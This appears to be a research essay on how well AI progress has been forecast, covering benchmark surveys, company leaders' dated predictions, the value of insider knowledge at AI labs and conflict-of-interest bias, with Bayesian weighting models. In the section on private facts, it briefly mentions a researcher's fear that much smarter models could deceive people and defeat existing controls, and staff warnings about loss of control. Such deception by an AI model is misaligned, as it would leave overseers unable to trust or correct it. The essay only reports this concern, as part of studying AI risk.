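The median was close on three of the five benchmarks, too high on SWE-Bench Verified and well short on Cybench. Some respondents had an advantage, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Even so, these readers, a self-selected group of enthusiasts, were more accurate on FrontierMath than the carefully recruited LEAP panel. They forecast 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panelists, asked later in the year, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

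They did less well on revenue and on risk. Only 58% of their 80% intervals for revenue contained the true figure, compared with 70–87% on the benchmarks. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would get by always forecasting 50%.

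### Company leaders' dated predictions

AI company leaders' best-known predictions have been less accurate than Todd's verdict implies. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, put the figure that September at about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that went into production. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, marks Amodei's prediction false and Musk's mostly false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's unsigned scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counts as a miss.

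Larger predictions are still unresolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027.

Collections like these over-represent striking claims. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 predictions, nine of which overestimated AI progress, but its compiler acknowledges that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Most of the 12 also came from people who do not lead AI companies.

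The scoring method can change who appears to have been right. In 2024 Aidan McLau, another person in the collection, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. An AI researcher who expected success in 2054 might have said 1% and received a better score of 0.0001. The solution that Todd counts came about nine months after McLau's deadline and about 28 years before the researcher's date. People who expect slow progress score better on questions with short deadlines, even when they are much further from the true date. Leaders often attach short deadlines to their claims, so counting hits and misses makes them look less accurate than comparing dates would.

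Another method is to compare the pace of progress with the pace predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, an advance predicted for a year ahead arrives after 16 months. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was slower than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario. They note that other ways of averaging the same results give figures as high as 84%. They also thought the scenario was fairly accurate in describing how coding agents would change professional work in 2025, which makes the scorecard's verdict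 on Altman seem harsh.

Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, but the scenario is not an insider forecast in the sense used here. It is still useful evidence about views like those of company leaders, because it expected a similar pace of progress and put numbers on it. Its predictions were typically early by about a third of the waiting time, a much smaller error than AI researchers made about mathematics.

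### When experts expected too much

AI's effect on real work has been harder to forecast than its performance on benchmarks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. The developers predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 24%, and specialists in machine learning and economics, from universities and industry, also predicted a substantial reduction. Instead, the developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

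METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers its data unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the new data to estimate that AI reduced completion time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected a substantial saving. Developers could therefore tell, to some extent, where AI would help. Both developers and specialists were still wrong about the average effect in early 2025, but that error concerns tools that companies have since replaced.

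An earlier tournament showed a similar division between benchmarks and other measures. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts showed no clear bias across all the questions. Some of the non-benchmark measures had little to do with AI, such as rankings of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Even so, a group's apparent skill depends on whether the organiser asks about test scores or about effects outside the laboratory.

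### Many misses or one surprise?

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so a forecaster who misjudges the general pace will be wrong about most of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. The pace increased in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's single-number index of AI capabilities, the best models have since gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Todd says his early forecasts were too low largely because it was not yet clear whether the faster trend would last.

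The four XPT outcomes are weaker evidence if they were correlated, and nobody has measured that correlation for these questions. Suppose that a group is calibrated and that the table's percentages are the probabilities it gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. If the four outcomes were independent, the group's average would be as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% in about one in 1,000 tournaments, and as low as the experts' 24.6% in about one in 25. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single result, and the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true figures lie somewhere between, so the superforecasters' record could be strong evidence that they were miscalibrated or only weak evidence.

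More benchmarks would not help much. If each pair of *n* results has a correlation of *ρ*, the results together carry about as much information about a forecaster's average error as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent results. With a correlation of 0.8, four benchmarks are equivalent to 1.18 independent results, forty are equivalent to 1.24, and no number of benchmarks can exceed 1.25.

However, there was probably more than one surprise. Superforecasters had already underestimated benchmark progress two years in a row when Steinhardt's experiment ended in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Forecasters also underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which depends on customers and prices as well as capability.

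### Would always saying "sooner" look like skill?

A group that predicts fast progress on every question will score well while progress is fast. Looking at fields where progress was slow can help separate this habit from real knowledge. The XPT's experts were less accurate than superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture, which suggests that some of their success on AI came from a general optimism about technology. This evidence is limited because specialists in climate technology and AI are mostly different people.

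In some periods, AI progress has been closer to expectations. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted the dates of 32 milestones. Six years after the survey, it judged their overall accuracy "just right". Moving every predicted date earlier would not have made the forecasts more accurate over those years.

The 2025 survey allows a more direct test, because its respondents differed in how soon they expected human-level machines. On the benchmark questions, those who expected them by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected them later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. This difference is negligible on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2, so expecting human-level AI soon had little effect on accuracy in a year when the crowd's benchmark forecasts were about right.

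Some people with short timelines showed skill beyond a tendency to say "sooner". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among 413 participants, three of its staff, who produced *AI 2027*, ranked well: Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than the crowd expected. They did worst on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, where they expected too much progress. The three had agreed to publish their names alongside their forecasts, so they may not be typical of the project's staff.

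The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts, but it would also be another result of the same fast progress. The tournament's questions on hydrogen costs and carbon capture, which also resolve in 2030, will give a better idea of whether experts know more about the pace of technology or are simply more optimistic about it.

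## What do people inside AI companies know that others do not?

Staff at frontier AI companies learn about new models, training methods and safety problems before anyone else. A well-connected outside researcher estimates that this access gives them about two and a half months of foresight. That helps substantially with questions that resolve within a year but very little with questions about 2050, unless the private information concerns how AI could cause harm and not just when.

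### Kinds of private information

Most obviously, insiders know about their companies' unreleased models. Mills's Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), an account of the story on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. Outsiders see some of the results, such as an unreleased Claude model's work on the Riemann hypothesis, but not the models.

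Regulators are not much better informed than other outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which officials need information about internal systems before they can use their powers to obtain it. Employees' knowledge may also be incomplete. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the capabilities of the newest unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether companies test internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release. If they don't, employees may discover a dangerous flaw only when something goes wrong.

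*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the fullest account of the other kinds of inside knowledge. They consider safety practice the most important area. Employees know which problems arise when a company trains a model to behave well, and how the company deals with them. One example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Buck and Anders most want to know how a company combines this training with the training that makes models more capable. A reply under their article objects that companies already publish a good deal about character training, but the published principles do not show how the two are combined.

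They rate secrets about algorithms as least important, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones. But some secrets mattered to forecasters. For example, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them.

Companies also have data on how much AI speeds up their own research. These data are directly relevant to whether progress will accelerate, but much of the evidence comes from asking employees. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff estimated that AI sped up coding about fourfold on average. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Developers in METR's trial, for example, thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

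The last kind of knowledge is how an organisation behaves under pressure, including how its managers react to evidence that a model is unsafe. Buck and Anders point out that this isn't strictly secret, but it is hard to judge from outside and hard to generalise from one company to another.

### What inside access is worth

In May 2026 Buck, who drafted the article, estimated that joining a frontier company, with the usual access to its private information, would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing now everything Buck would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months or so. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has surveyed them properly, and Buck is "not very sure" of the figure.

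The estimate also depends on which outsiders are compared with insiders. Buck talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours and occasional leaks. A superforecaster with no such contacts would presumably be further behind.

Insiders' leads were sometimes much longer in the past. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders think competition has since shortened these delays. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model but still published test results a month after staff began using it. People with inside access can also be surprised. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most employees of US companies expected.

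Employees mainly know about their own company, and often only part of it. Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee has more than half of the information that the chief executive has and a well-connected outsider lacks. Employees learn about competitors through rumours and announcements, like everyone else. Ten employees of one company therefore bring a panel much less private information than ten employees of different companies.

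Replies to the article give reasons both to raise the estimate and to lower it. One says that people inside a lab work on promising ideas years before the lab knows whether they will succeed, and that knowing about this work is a better guide to the future than public discussion. Another warns that employees who believe they have the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

Buck and Anders expect the gap to shrink at first and then perhaps grow. A company that used AI to speed up its research and pulled clearly ahead would be under less pressure to release its best models, and each month of secrecy would hide more progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews in which half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question also expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while 20% expected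 a public release. Others mentioned forces working against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting.

The gap may already have widened. According to IT之家, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating by November 2026 whether to stop releasing their most advanced models altogether. If the companies do stop, 2.5 months will be too low an estimate of the gap.

### Why the advantage fades with the horizon

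A simple model shows how much a fixed lead improves forecasts over different time horizons. Suppose that a quantity, such as a measure of AI capability, changes unpredictably, and that each month adds the same amount *v* to the variance of a forecast (the expected squared error). A forecast *T* months ahead then has variance *vT*. An insider with a lead of *L* months already knows the first *L* months of changes, so the variance falls to *v*(*T* − *L*), a reduction of *L*/*T*. The table applies this to a lead of 2.5 months and gives the typical error as the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

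| Forecast horizon | Variance removed | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 83% | 59% |
| 1 year | 21% | 11% |
| 5 years | 4% | 2% |
| 24 years (to 2050) | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Even a longer lead helps little on distant questions. A ten-month lead, as with o1, would remove 83% of the variance on a one-year question but only 3.5% on a 24-year one. An insider would need a five-year lead to have the same proportional advantage on a question about 2050 as on one about next year.

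A small consistent bias can cancel the insider's small advantage. A forecaster's mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so an insider whose bias exceeds √(*L*/*T*) standard deviations is less accurate than an unbiased outsider. That threshold is 0.46 standard deviations at one year but 0.09 at 24 years, when even a slight tendency to expect too much or too little would be enough.

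Central banking offers a partial test, because the staff of the US Federal Reserve make private economic forecasts that researchers can later compare with outsiders' forecasts. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) found that from 1992 to 2001 the staff had a clear advantage only at very short horizons. They had lost the advantage they held in earlier decades when forecasting one year ahead. This fits the model, but *Revisiting the Greenbook's relative forecasting performance* reports that the staff's advantage on inflation grew with the horizon, which a simple head start cannot explain.

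A longer record suggests that neither group should replace the other. In *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García compared 318 Federal Reserve staff forecasts of inflation over the coming year, made between 1980 and 2019, with the consensus of private forecasters. The mean squared error was 1.63 for the staff, 1.58 for the private forecasters and 1.54 for a simple average of the two. The staff were more accurate than the private forecasters in the early years and less accurate from the early 2000s.

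### Private facts that matter for decades

The model treats private information as news that arrives early, but some private information is more like knowledge of the rules that decision-makers follow. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that before the 1990s Federal Reserve staff may have known better than outsiders how much inflation policymakers would tolerate. That would have helped the staff forecast far beyond the next quarter, an advantage that would have lasted until the bank became more open about its aims. In an AI company, the equivalent might be knowing whether managers would delay a profitable product after a worrying safety test.

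The model also assumes that one month's surprise does not help predict the next month's. But reasoning models have improved faster than other models on Epoch AI's index, so people who knew about o1 ten months early had a clue about later progress as well as about o1 itself. They still could not know how long the faster progress would last.

The most important exception is information about how AI could cause harm. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 20% if today's safety methods fail on stronger models and 2% if they work. An outsider who thinks the two cases equally likely would forecast 11%. An insider sees test results that are four times as likely if the methods fail as if they work. This raises the insider's estimate of the chance of failure from 50% to 80%, and the forecast to 16.4%. Equally strong evidence that the methods work would lower the forecast to 5.6%.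 The calculation does not depend on the forecast's horizon, so the information is as valuable for 2050 as for next year. Even so, in this example it changes the outsider's forecast by less than a factor of two, while the groups in this debate often differ by a factor of ten.

It is hard to tell how many employees know anything this informative. Buck and Anders report that inside information moderately changed some employees' views on whether AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend, while others say it made little difference. IT之家 describes a similar split between insiders who believe researchers can solve the problem of controlling the strongest models and others who want companies to stop training new ones. Outsiders can also assess some of the arguments without seeing an unreleased model. For example, one researcher feared that models much smarter than people would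 be able to deceive them, which would defeat most existing controls.

Insiders' knowledge may also help with only part of a question. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that managers forecasting their company's annual earnings had better information than outside analysts about matters specific to the firm, but that analysts were more accurate when the firm's fortunes followed the wider economy. An AI catastrophe would likewise depend partly on one company's safety measures and partly on governments, attackers and competitors, about which the company's staff have little private information.

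### Intelligence analysts and the "30% better" claim

People who doubt the value of inside information often cite the finding that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with classified access by 30%. The claim comes from David Ignatius's November 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*. Citing a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Ignatius wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. Tetlock told Ignatius that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make them less accurate.

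The study people usually cite in support, by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, did not test this. Leech and Yagudin (2022) explain in their critical review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, that the study compared a prediction market, in which intelligence analysts traded on the outcomes of events, with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. That method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues found the method 34.7% more accurate than the market on 139 questions.

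In the same study, however, the project's volunteers did about as well using an ordinary prediction market as the analysts did in theirs, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Leech and Yagudin conclude that part of the 34.7% came from the method used to combine the forecasts. Nobody knows how accurate the analysts would have been with the same method.

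The study didn't isolate superforecasters either. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, acknowledge that the winning method used both regular forecasters and superforecasters. The closest they have to a direct comparison is from the following year, when a market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the same method. They add that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the 30% figure may have come from other data.

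The tie between the two markets is the most useful result for weighting insiders, because both groups used a similar method. Classified access gave the analysts no visible advantage. However, the analysts had volunteered, and *Too soon to tell* (2019) suggests that such volunteers may be better forecasters than their colleagues. If so, the tie makes classified access look more useful than it was. Private information could be more useful in AI, because outsiders can learn much less about an unreleased model than about elections and wars, which journalists cover closely.

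*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that reading the intelligence agencies' own reports did not, on average, make analysts' forecasts more accurate. When analysts moved their probabilities in the direction opposite to what a report implied, they tended to be right to do so.

### Overrating secret information

People also tend to trust information more when they think it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found this in three experiments on US foreign policy. Participants gave secret information more weight when making recommendations, rated government documents more highly when they were labelled secret, and thought better of other people's decisions that relied on secret information. The effect on ratings was modest. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives average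 scores of 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11.

In a comment under Richey's article, someone signing as Dick Heuer objects that this preference for secret information is a bias only if secret information is no more reliable than public information. Another commenter replies that participants rated the same information differently depending on its label. Both points apply to AI companies. Employees' private information probably is better than public information on some questions, such as what the next model will be able to do. But a panel's organiser usually can't see that information, and so can't tell whether an employee's forecast deserves extra weight or only seems to because of where the employee works.

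## How do conflicts of interest bias forecasts, and can the bias be corrected?

Researchers have measured bias from conflicts of interest in several other fields. Stock analysts recommended the shares of their banks' clients too readily, and drug and device studies are about 27% more likely to find a product effective when industry pays for them. Nobody has measured a similar bias in AI forecasts, and its direction is unclear because staff at AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. If the size and direction of a bias are known, the best correction is to subtract it. Otherwise, the biased forecaster should get less weight but should seldom be excluded entirely.

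### Misstatement, motivated belief and selection

An interest can lead someone to deliberately misstate what they believe. It can also change what they believe, usually because they examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. People also choose jobs that fit views they already hold. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon, and thinks a careful company can manage the risks, is more likely to join an AI company than someone who thinks the technology is overrated or too dangerous to build. This selection skews the average opinion of a company's staff even if the job never changes anyone's mind.

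A confidential survey might get honest answers from employees who shade the truth in public, but it would not correct bias in their sincere beliefs, whether they formed those beliefs before or after taking the job.

### Stock analysts and their banks' clients

Investment banks help companies sell shares to the public, and many also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examined 391 US companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991. It compared 112 "buy" recommendations from the bank that led the company's share sale with 102 from other firms. The table gives average returns relative to companies of similar size.

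| Period | Recommended by the company's own bank | Recommended by other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The gap after a year was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after adjusting for company size, timing and industry. Differences in skill don't explain it, because at 12 of the 14 largest banks, recommendations of other banks' clients did better than recommendations of the bank's own. The banks also tended to recommend their clients after the price had fallen, when the clients most needed support.

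A bank learns a lot about a company while preparing its share sale, so its analysts could have been more accurate despite the conflict. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, found some support for this among already-listed companies selling more shares. Analysts at the banks leading these sales were more favourable than other analysts, but the shares they recommended did no worse afterwards. Lin and McNichols suggest that better access to information may have offset any bias. Their method also differed, since they stopped counting returns once an analyst changed the recommendation.

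A biased forecast can still contain useful information. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 "top picks", the shares that analysts at 113 brokerage firms recommended most strongly between 1999 and 2016. The companies picked were more likely to be banking clients than those with ordinary "buy" recommendations, but their shares were also better investments.

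### Did the insiders believe what they said?

*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) separates misstatement from sincere optimism by comparing analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Small investors mostly follow the recommendations, while large investors discount them and follow the forecasts. An analyst who sincerely liked a company would be optimistic in both.

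Analysts whose banks had led a company's share sale made recommendations above the consensus 69% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were lower on average than other analysts'. Those who gave the most favourable recommendations also gave the lowest earnings forecasts, which a company could then easily beat. This pattern is hard to explain without some deliberate distortion. Michaely and Womack had asked 26 finance professionals to explain the results of Michaely and Womack's own study, and 23 chose strategic behaviour over honest optimism, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers.

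Insiders in the US housing boom seem to have been sincere. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities. If these managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to housing. *Distorted beliefs and financial sector*, by the same researchers, discusses wishful thinking and groupthink as possible reasons for such errors. A similar test for AI might look at whether employees sell their company shares when they can, although people sell shares for many reasons.

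### Drug studies and nuclear costs

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Some of the difference may arise because companies pay to test products that already look promising.

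The standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) mentions that sponsors can influence the outcome through how questions are framed and studies are designed. If AI forecasts resemble drug studies in this respect, an organiser can't rely on well-argued explanations as a sign that a forecaster is unbiased, and it also matters who writes the questions.

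People in an industry can be more pessimistic about it than outsiders, as surveys on nuclear power show. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building reactors in 2030. Industry experts' estimates were about 32% higher than academics', and public-sector experts' were 14% higher than academics'. Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, materials, licensing and permits. Europeans, who had more recent experience of reactors going over budget, also gave higher estimates than Americans.

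Financial interests could also have contributed to the gap. A company seeking subsidies might prefer a high estimate, and an academic seeking money for reactor research might prefer a low one. The study did not test who was right, so the gap could reflect industry's experience, academics' optimism or both. An analyst who automatically raised or lowered industry's cost estimates could therefore make the error worse.

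### Interests on every side of the AI debate

Stock analysts have an obvious incentive to be optimistic, because banks want their clients' shares to rise. In AI, the direction of the incentive depends on the forecaster and the question. The table lists plausible motives, but none of them is evidence that a particular person has distorted a forecast.

| Group | Possible gains from high estimates of AI's power or danger | Possible gains from low estimates |
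|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their leaders | Investment, recruits, rules that smaller rivals can't afford, a reputation for responsibility | Lighter regulation, less legal liability, customers' trust |
| Lab staff | More valuable shares if AI looks powerful, standing among colleagues who worry about safety | More valuable shares if rules stay light, a clear conscience about the job |
| Safety researchers | Donations, influence, a reason for their careers | Good relations with companies that might hire them or give them access |
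| Academic critics of AI risk | Little, apart from money for safety research | Support for other research priorities, consistency with earlier scepticism |
| Superforecasters | Clients who want advice on AI risk | A reputation for sober judgement, consistency with earlier low forecasts |

Predicting that AI will be powerful is different from predicting that it will be dangerous, and a company gains most with investors by predicting that AI will soon be very powerful and that its own systems will be safe. The prospect of regulation can push a company to either overstate or understate risk, since a leading company might welcome costly safety rules that keep competitors out but oppose rules that delay its next model. Liability gives companies a clearer reason to avoid stating high risks. If a chief executive writes that a product has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a court could later treat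 this as proof that the company knew of the danger.

Outsiders have no shares in AI companies, but many have other conflicts of interest. An organisation whose donors want it to prevent human extinction would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is negligible, and its staff would be questioning the value of their own work. An academic who has built a career on the limits of current AI has a similar reason to resist evidence of rapid progress.

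A list of forecasters' current employers will miss some conflicts of interest. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, considered the pressure on stock analysts to win business from potential clients as well as existing ones. A university researcher who hopes for a job, a grant or early model access from an AI company is in a similar position.

Public commitments can bias even a forecaster with no money at stake. Michaely and Womack note that a bank that has sold shares at $18 may feel bound to call them attractive at $14. Someone known for putting the risk of extinction at 50%, or at 0.1%, may feel similar pressure to fit new evidence to the old number. Superforecasters have some protection against this, since their reputation depends on accuracy and they have recently revised their views on AI more than experts have. But that protection is weak for forecasts of extinction,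 because nobody will be able to score them.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By this Anthropic meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. Dario Amodei had earlier said that such a system could also work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies.

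Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, sets out criteria for checking Anthropic's prediction. Powerful AI should be able to advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, and most other remote white-collar work. If AI systems clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The post estimates a chance of about 6% that the prediction will come true.

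Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the prediction, because it makes the company look important to investors and officials. But the prediction also included a date, so anyone can check whether it turns out to be wrong. The author knew of no other AI company with an official date, so people who judge the industry by official dates hear only from the company most willing to commit to one. Anthropic's staff may not all agree with the prediction. When the post appeared, some employees estimated that AI was speeding up their work by only 20–40%, which was hard to reconcile with full automation of research about 18 months later.

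Progress has since been faster than the sceptical forecast assumed. Extending METR's trend, the post predicted a time horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and METR measured slightly more than that for a preview of Mythos in May. The post also predicted that AI would make research engineering perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in coding in April 2026, though such estimates are unreliable. According to Todd, AI has also solved a Millennium Prize problem, and proving unsolved theorems is one of the abilities Amodei described. But companies still need people to direct their AI research, so the most important part of his prediction has not come true yet.

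The result in July 2027 will be limited evidence about bias, because neither a success nor a miss would show whether Anthropic's forecast was sincere. Anthropic gave no probability. If "we expect" meant 50%, a miss would be 1.9 times as likely under the sceptic's 6% forecast as under Anthropic's. An observer who began with equal trust in the two would then have 65% confidence in the sceptic. A success would be 8.3 times as likely under Anthropic's forecast as under the sceptic's, and the same observer would then have 89% confidence in Anthropic.

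The disagreement also goes against the common assumption that forecasts follow the forecaster's interests. The Redwood Research author rejected the most alarming date, even though Redwood works on AI safety and might seem to benefit from predictions that dangerous systems are about to arrive. The author still thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years.

### Does a warning against one's own interest deserve extra weight?

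People often treat the staff warnings of September 2026 as especially credible because the speakers had something to lose. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of racing to superintelligence because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab. This is an accusation of motivated belief, since a company that trusts only itself has a moral reason to do what is also profitable. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes support from Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

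A simple model shows how much a warning of this kind should count. Suppose an employee has an 80% chance of becoming worried if the danger is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. For both a warning and silence, the table shows the probability if the danger is serious divided by the probability if it isn't. A value of 1 would mean no information about the danger.

| How employees behave | Value of a warning | Value of silence |
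|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Half of the worried stay silent | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 30% of the unworried give a warning anyway | 2.0 | 0.25 |

When speaking out carries a penalty, a warning deserves the same weight as an honest opinion, but silence is no longer very reassuring. The warning may deserve extra weight if the penalty mainly silences people with weak evidence, because those who still speak then know more than the average worried employee. But those who speak may instead be very sure of something on poor evidence. When people can gain from giving a warning, it deserves half as much weight.

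Stock recommendations offer some support for a bonus. UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says* describes a comparison of investment banks and research firms with no banking business, from 1996 to mid-2003. The independent firms' "buy" recommendations beat the banks' by about 8 percentage points a year. The banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations, which went against their interests, beat the independents' by 4 points, or 4.5 according to University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?*. Brad Barber, one of the researchers, cautioned that the period was short.

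Investors also seem to have taken a "hold" to mean "sell" when it came from an analyst at the bank that had led the share sale. Lin and McNichols found that share prices fell more after these "hold" ratings than after "hold" ratings from other analysts. If executives at AI companies soften their public language, as Coxon claimed, it might be reasonable to treat a mild warning from one of them as a stronger one.

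That adjustment works only if the analyst knows in which direction the interest biases the forecast. A general warning about AI may help a company that wants to be known for its caution, but an accusation that the company itself is reckless almost certainly doesn't. Coxon's statement is therefore more likely to be against interest than an executive's remark that AI is dangerous. It is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because the leading companies employ thousands of people and a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small.

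### How much weight should a biased insider get?

Because expected squared error is variance plus squared bias, an analyst can work out when an insider's better information reduces error by more than the insider's bias adds. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because a change from 1% to 2% is much larger on this scale than one from 50% to 51%.

Suppose an outsider's forecast has no bias and an error variance of 1, while an insider's random error has a variance of 0.25. The insider also has a bias of unknown sign, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. If all the errors are independent and the insider gets a weight of *w* and the outsider 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has an expected squared error of *w*²(0.25 + *s*²) + (1 − *w*)². This error is smallest when *w* = 1/(1.25 + *s*²).

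| Standard deviation of the bias | Best weight for the insider | Error at the best weight | Error with equal weights | Error without the insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

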